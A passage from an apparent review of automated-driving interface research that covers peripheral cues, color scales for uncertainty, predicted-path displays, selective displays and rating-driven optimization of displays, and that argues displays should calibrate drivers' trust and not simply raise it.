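To avoid those glances, Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, developed light cues at the edge of the driver's view and vibration cues in the seat, which people can notice without looking straight at them. In a simulator comparison with the heartbeat display, the new display required fewer monitoring glances and less effort, and kept the benefits for trust and driving performance.

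Signaling doubt with light or vibration solves one of the main problems with a picture on a center screen, which is that the driver has to be looking at it. But light and vibration can't easily show which of several pedestrians the car is unsure about. They can prompt a driver to look up, but the driver then has to find the hazard. A vibrating seat is also much more like an alarm than a flickering marker is, so the risk of alarm fatigue is probably higher.

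Kunze also tried a more detailed display, which showed doubt about driving functions such as steering and speed control separately. The results suggested that designers should pay particular attention to drivers' workload when adding such detail. Marking every pedestrian and vehicle would add far more detail. A car could combine the two approaches, with a light that prompts the driver to look up and a mark on the windshield that shows where the object it is unsure about is located.

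### Which marks people read as doubt

If a display marks doubt on the road scene itself, drivers have to understand the mark without a legend. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) compared 11 ways of varying a mark, including its color, size, transparency, sharpness and flashing speed. In the study, 46 participants saw pictures of a road with colored areas beside the lane or bars across it. These marks moved or flashed in two of the 11 comparisons. For each way of varying the mark, participants ranked three versions by urgency.

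The sorting score is the average share of the three possible pairs that people put in the more common order. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and random sorting would give about 0.5. Color, which went from blue through purple to red, scored 0.96 for marks about steering and 0.99 for those about braking and acceleration. Changing the coarseness of a pattern scored only 0.52 for braking and acceleration, so people barely agreed on which version was more urgent. Color was also the best liked, at about 80 points out of 100, while transparency, in second place for steering, got 68.

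The participants sorted by urgency because people in pilot tests had struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability. On maps, pale colors and blurred edges usually stand for doubtful data. These participants mostly reversed this convention, treating strong colors and sharp edges as more urgent. A designer who drew a doubtful pedestrian as a pale, blurry figure might therefore lead drivers to pay less attention to the person the car is most likely to lose track of.

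Red avoids that mistake, but a display may already use color for something else. In the silent-failure simulator, blue boxes marked pedestrians and red ones marked vehicles or obstacles. A display that uses color for confidence would have to show the type of object another way, such as by shape. People in the sorting task also saw all three colors side by side and had as much time as they liked, while a driver might see a single purple marker for half a second.

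Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, colored the paths a car predicts for other vehicles. In their first online study, 280 people in the United States each watched one two-minute video of a simulated city ride. They imagined being in a highly automated car and had nothing to supervise. Twelve versions of the video showed predicted paths as a line, a double line or a widening cone. Some paths turned from blue to red, or faded out, toward the far end, where the prediction was less certain. A thirteenth showed no paths.

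The paper's abstract concludes that color conveys uncertainty best, but the results section reports "no clear best visualization" and no significant difference between any version and the plain video. With only about 20 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference. Colley and colleagues chose the colored line partly because of the earlier sorting task, so this study isn't a second, independent result in favor of color. The evidence against fading is somewhat stronger, since people generally rated the ride as less understandable when the lines faded out.

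Another 238 people watched a video of a real ride lasting nearly seven minutes, with paths calculated by working prediction and planning software. Average trust was 3.71 out of 5 when the video showed the car's own planned path and 3.41 when it did not. All the paths in this study had the confidence colors, so the results can't show whether displaying doubt raised or lowered trust. One participant wrote that the colors made them doubt whether the car could drive itself.

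People who saw the predicted paths of other vehicles rated the car's steering and speed control more highly, even though a person was driving in the recording. They didn't rate the car's ability to recognize vehicles any differently. They don't seem to have learned much about detection from seeing doubt about the future displayed, and the display may have made the car seem to drive better.

Some of this applies to detected objects as well as predicted paths. If people can read a blue line as more certain and a red line as less certain, they can probably read boxes in those colors the same way. The software can draw a path only for a vehicle it has detected, so a vehicle without a line may be one it missed. Drivers would find a missing line as hard to notice as a missing box.

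The meaning of the colors doesn't carry over so well. Any prediction becomes less certain further into the future, so a line can turn red at its far end even when the software is working perfectly. Drivers would learn to expect this, but a red box around a pedestrian should be unusual and make the driver look at her.

Showing predicted paths can also hide doubt while appearing to show it. The software calculated six possible paths for each vehicle, but the video showed only the most likely one to avoid clutter. If the software gives a van a 40% chance of going straight and a 35% chance of turning across the car's path, the driver sees only a line going straight. An object marker also hides doubt when it shows only the most likely category.

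### Showing the picture only in difficult places

A display can also show its picture of the road only some of the time. In a driving simulator, 50 people aged 20 to 38 took the same seven-kilometer ride three times in the passenger seat of a highly automated car, where they could not intervene. On one ride, the center screen showed only the speed. On another, it also showed the detected road users, the traffic lights and the next maneuver throughout. On the remaining ride, this extra information appeared only for nine complicated situations, such as intersections, starting 10 seconds before the car reached them, and was visible for about a quarter of the ride.

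Passengers trusted the car more with either display than with the speed alone, and trust did not differ significantly between the two displays. People who had trusted automated cars less beforehand tended to feel safest with the permanent display, while those who had trusted them more felt safest with the selective one. Both groups found the selective display more attractive. A maker could therefore apparently remove the picture for three-quarters of a ride without reducing passengers' trust in the car.

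The choice of situations is the problem for a supervising driver. The researchers knew the route and picked the nine situations in advance. Passengers used a hand control to indicate discomfort during the rides, and they reported almost none outside the complicated situations. A display that appears where people feel uneasy will reassure them, but drivers also need help when they feel comfortable and the car is about to fail. The display might never appear for a pedestrian on an empty country road at night, and the driver would have no chance to see that the pedestrian's marker was missing.

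The car in this experiment drove without errors, so nobody could learn from either display what it couldn't do.

### Tuning a display to what people like

If people differ in how much they want to see, a program could adjust the display for each of them. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, tested this over three days with 74 people in the United States. Participants watched rides online in a simulated Level 4 car, which they did not have to supervise. The program could change 16 settings, such as whether to color detected objects, how transparent to make the coloring and how wide to draw the planned path.

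The method, Bayesian optimization, works by trial and error. The program picks settings, the person watches a 33-second ride and rates it, and the program uses all the ratings so far to estimate which settings to try next. It looks for designs that together score well on trust, perceived safety, understanding, acceptance, appearance and low mental effort. Some participants went through 10 or 15 rounds on the first day. Others started with a design they had made themselves or one averaged from the choices of eight experts. For the next two days, the program kept adjusting the display for one group and left it unchanged for another.

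Over the three days, the average usefulness rating was 6.29 out of 7 with continued adjustment and 4.93 without it. Trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 in the group with continued adjustment. Part of the improvement may have come from novelty or practice with the display, since mental effort fell mostly between the first and second days.

The program met its goals, but one of them was higher trust, so the rise in trust doesn't show that trust became better calibrated. None of the 16 settings controlled how many errors or how much doubt the display showed. Colley and colleagues measured only people's opinions, and they note that situation awareness and takeovers still need testing because the design changes could affect how people monitor the car.

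A program that could also control the smoothing might well increase it. Passengers felt less safe when they heard more wrong announcements. If visible errors also lowered their ratings, the program would learn to hide them. The heartbeat display led to safer takeovers, but people disliked having to check it, so a program guided by their ratings might have removed it. Research on naive realism also found that people can prefer displays they perform worse with.

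Preferences can still be a fair guide to whether a display is easy to read. In the sorting task, the color scale that people liked best was also the one they ordered most consistently, and people preferred the marks they could sort quickly. But preferences are a poor guide to whether a display reveals what the car can't do, because people can't tell that information is missing if they have never seen it.

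A carmaker could use the same method to make drivers' estimates of the car's abilities more accurate, instead of maximizing their trust. Suppose a car detects 90 out of 100 pedestrians at night. With one display, drivers guess that it detects 98 and rate their trust at 4.6 out of 5. With another, they guess 91 and rate their trust at 3.9. A program that maximizes trust would choose the first display, but one that minimizes the error in drivers' guesses would choose the second, because they overestimate by 1 pedestrian instead of 8. The second program would have to compare guesses with actual detection rates separately for night and day, and for crossings and motorways. Otherwise it might choose a display that gives drivers the right average but leaves them, like Ana, with the wrong idea of where the car fails.
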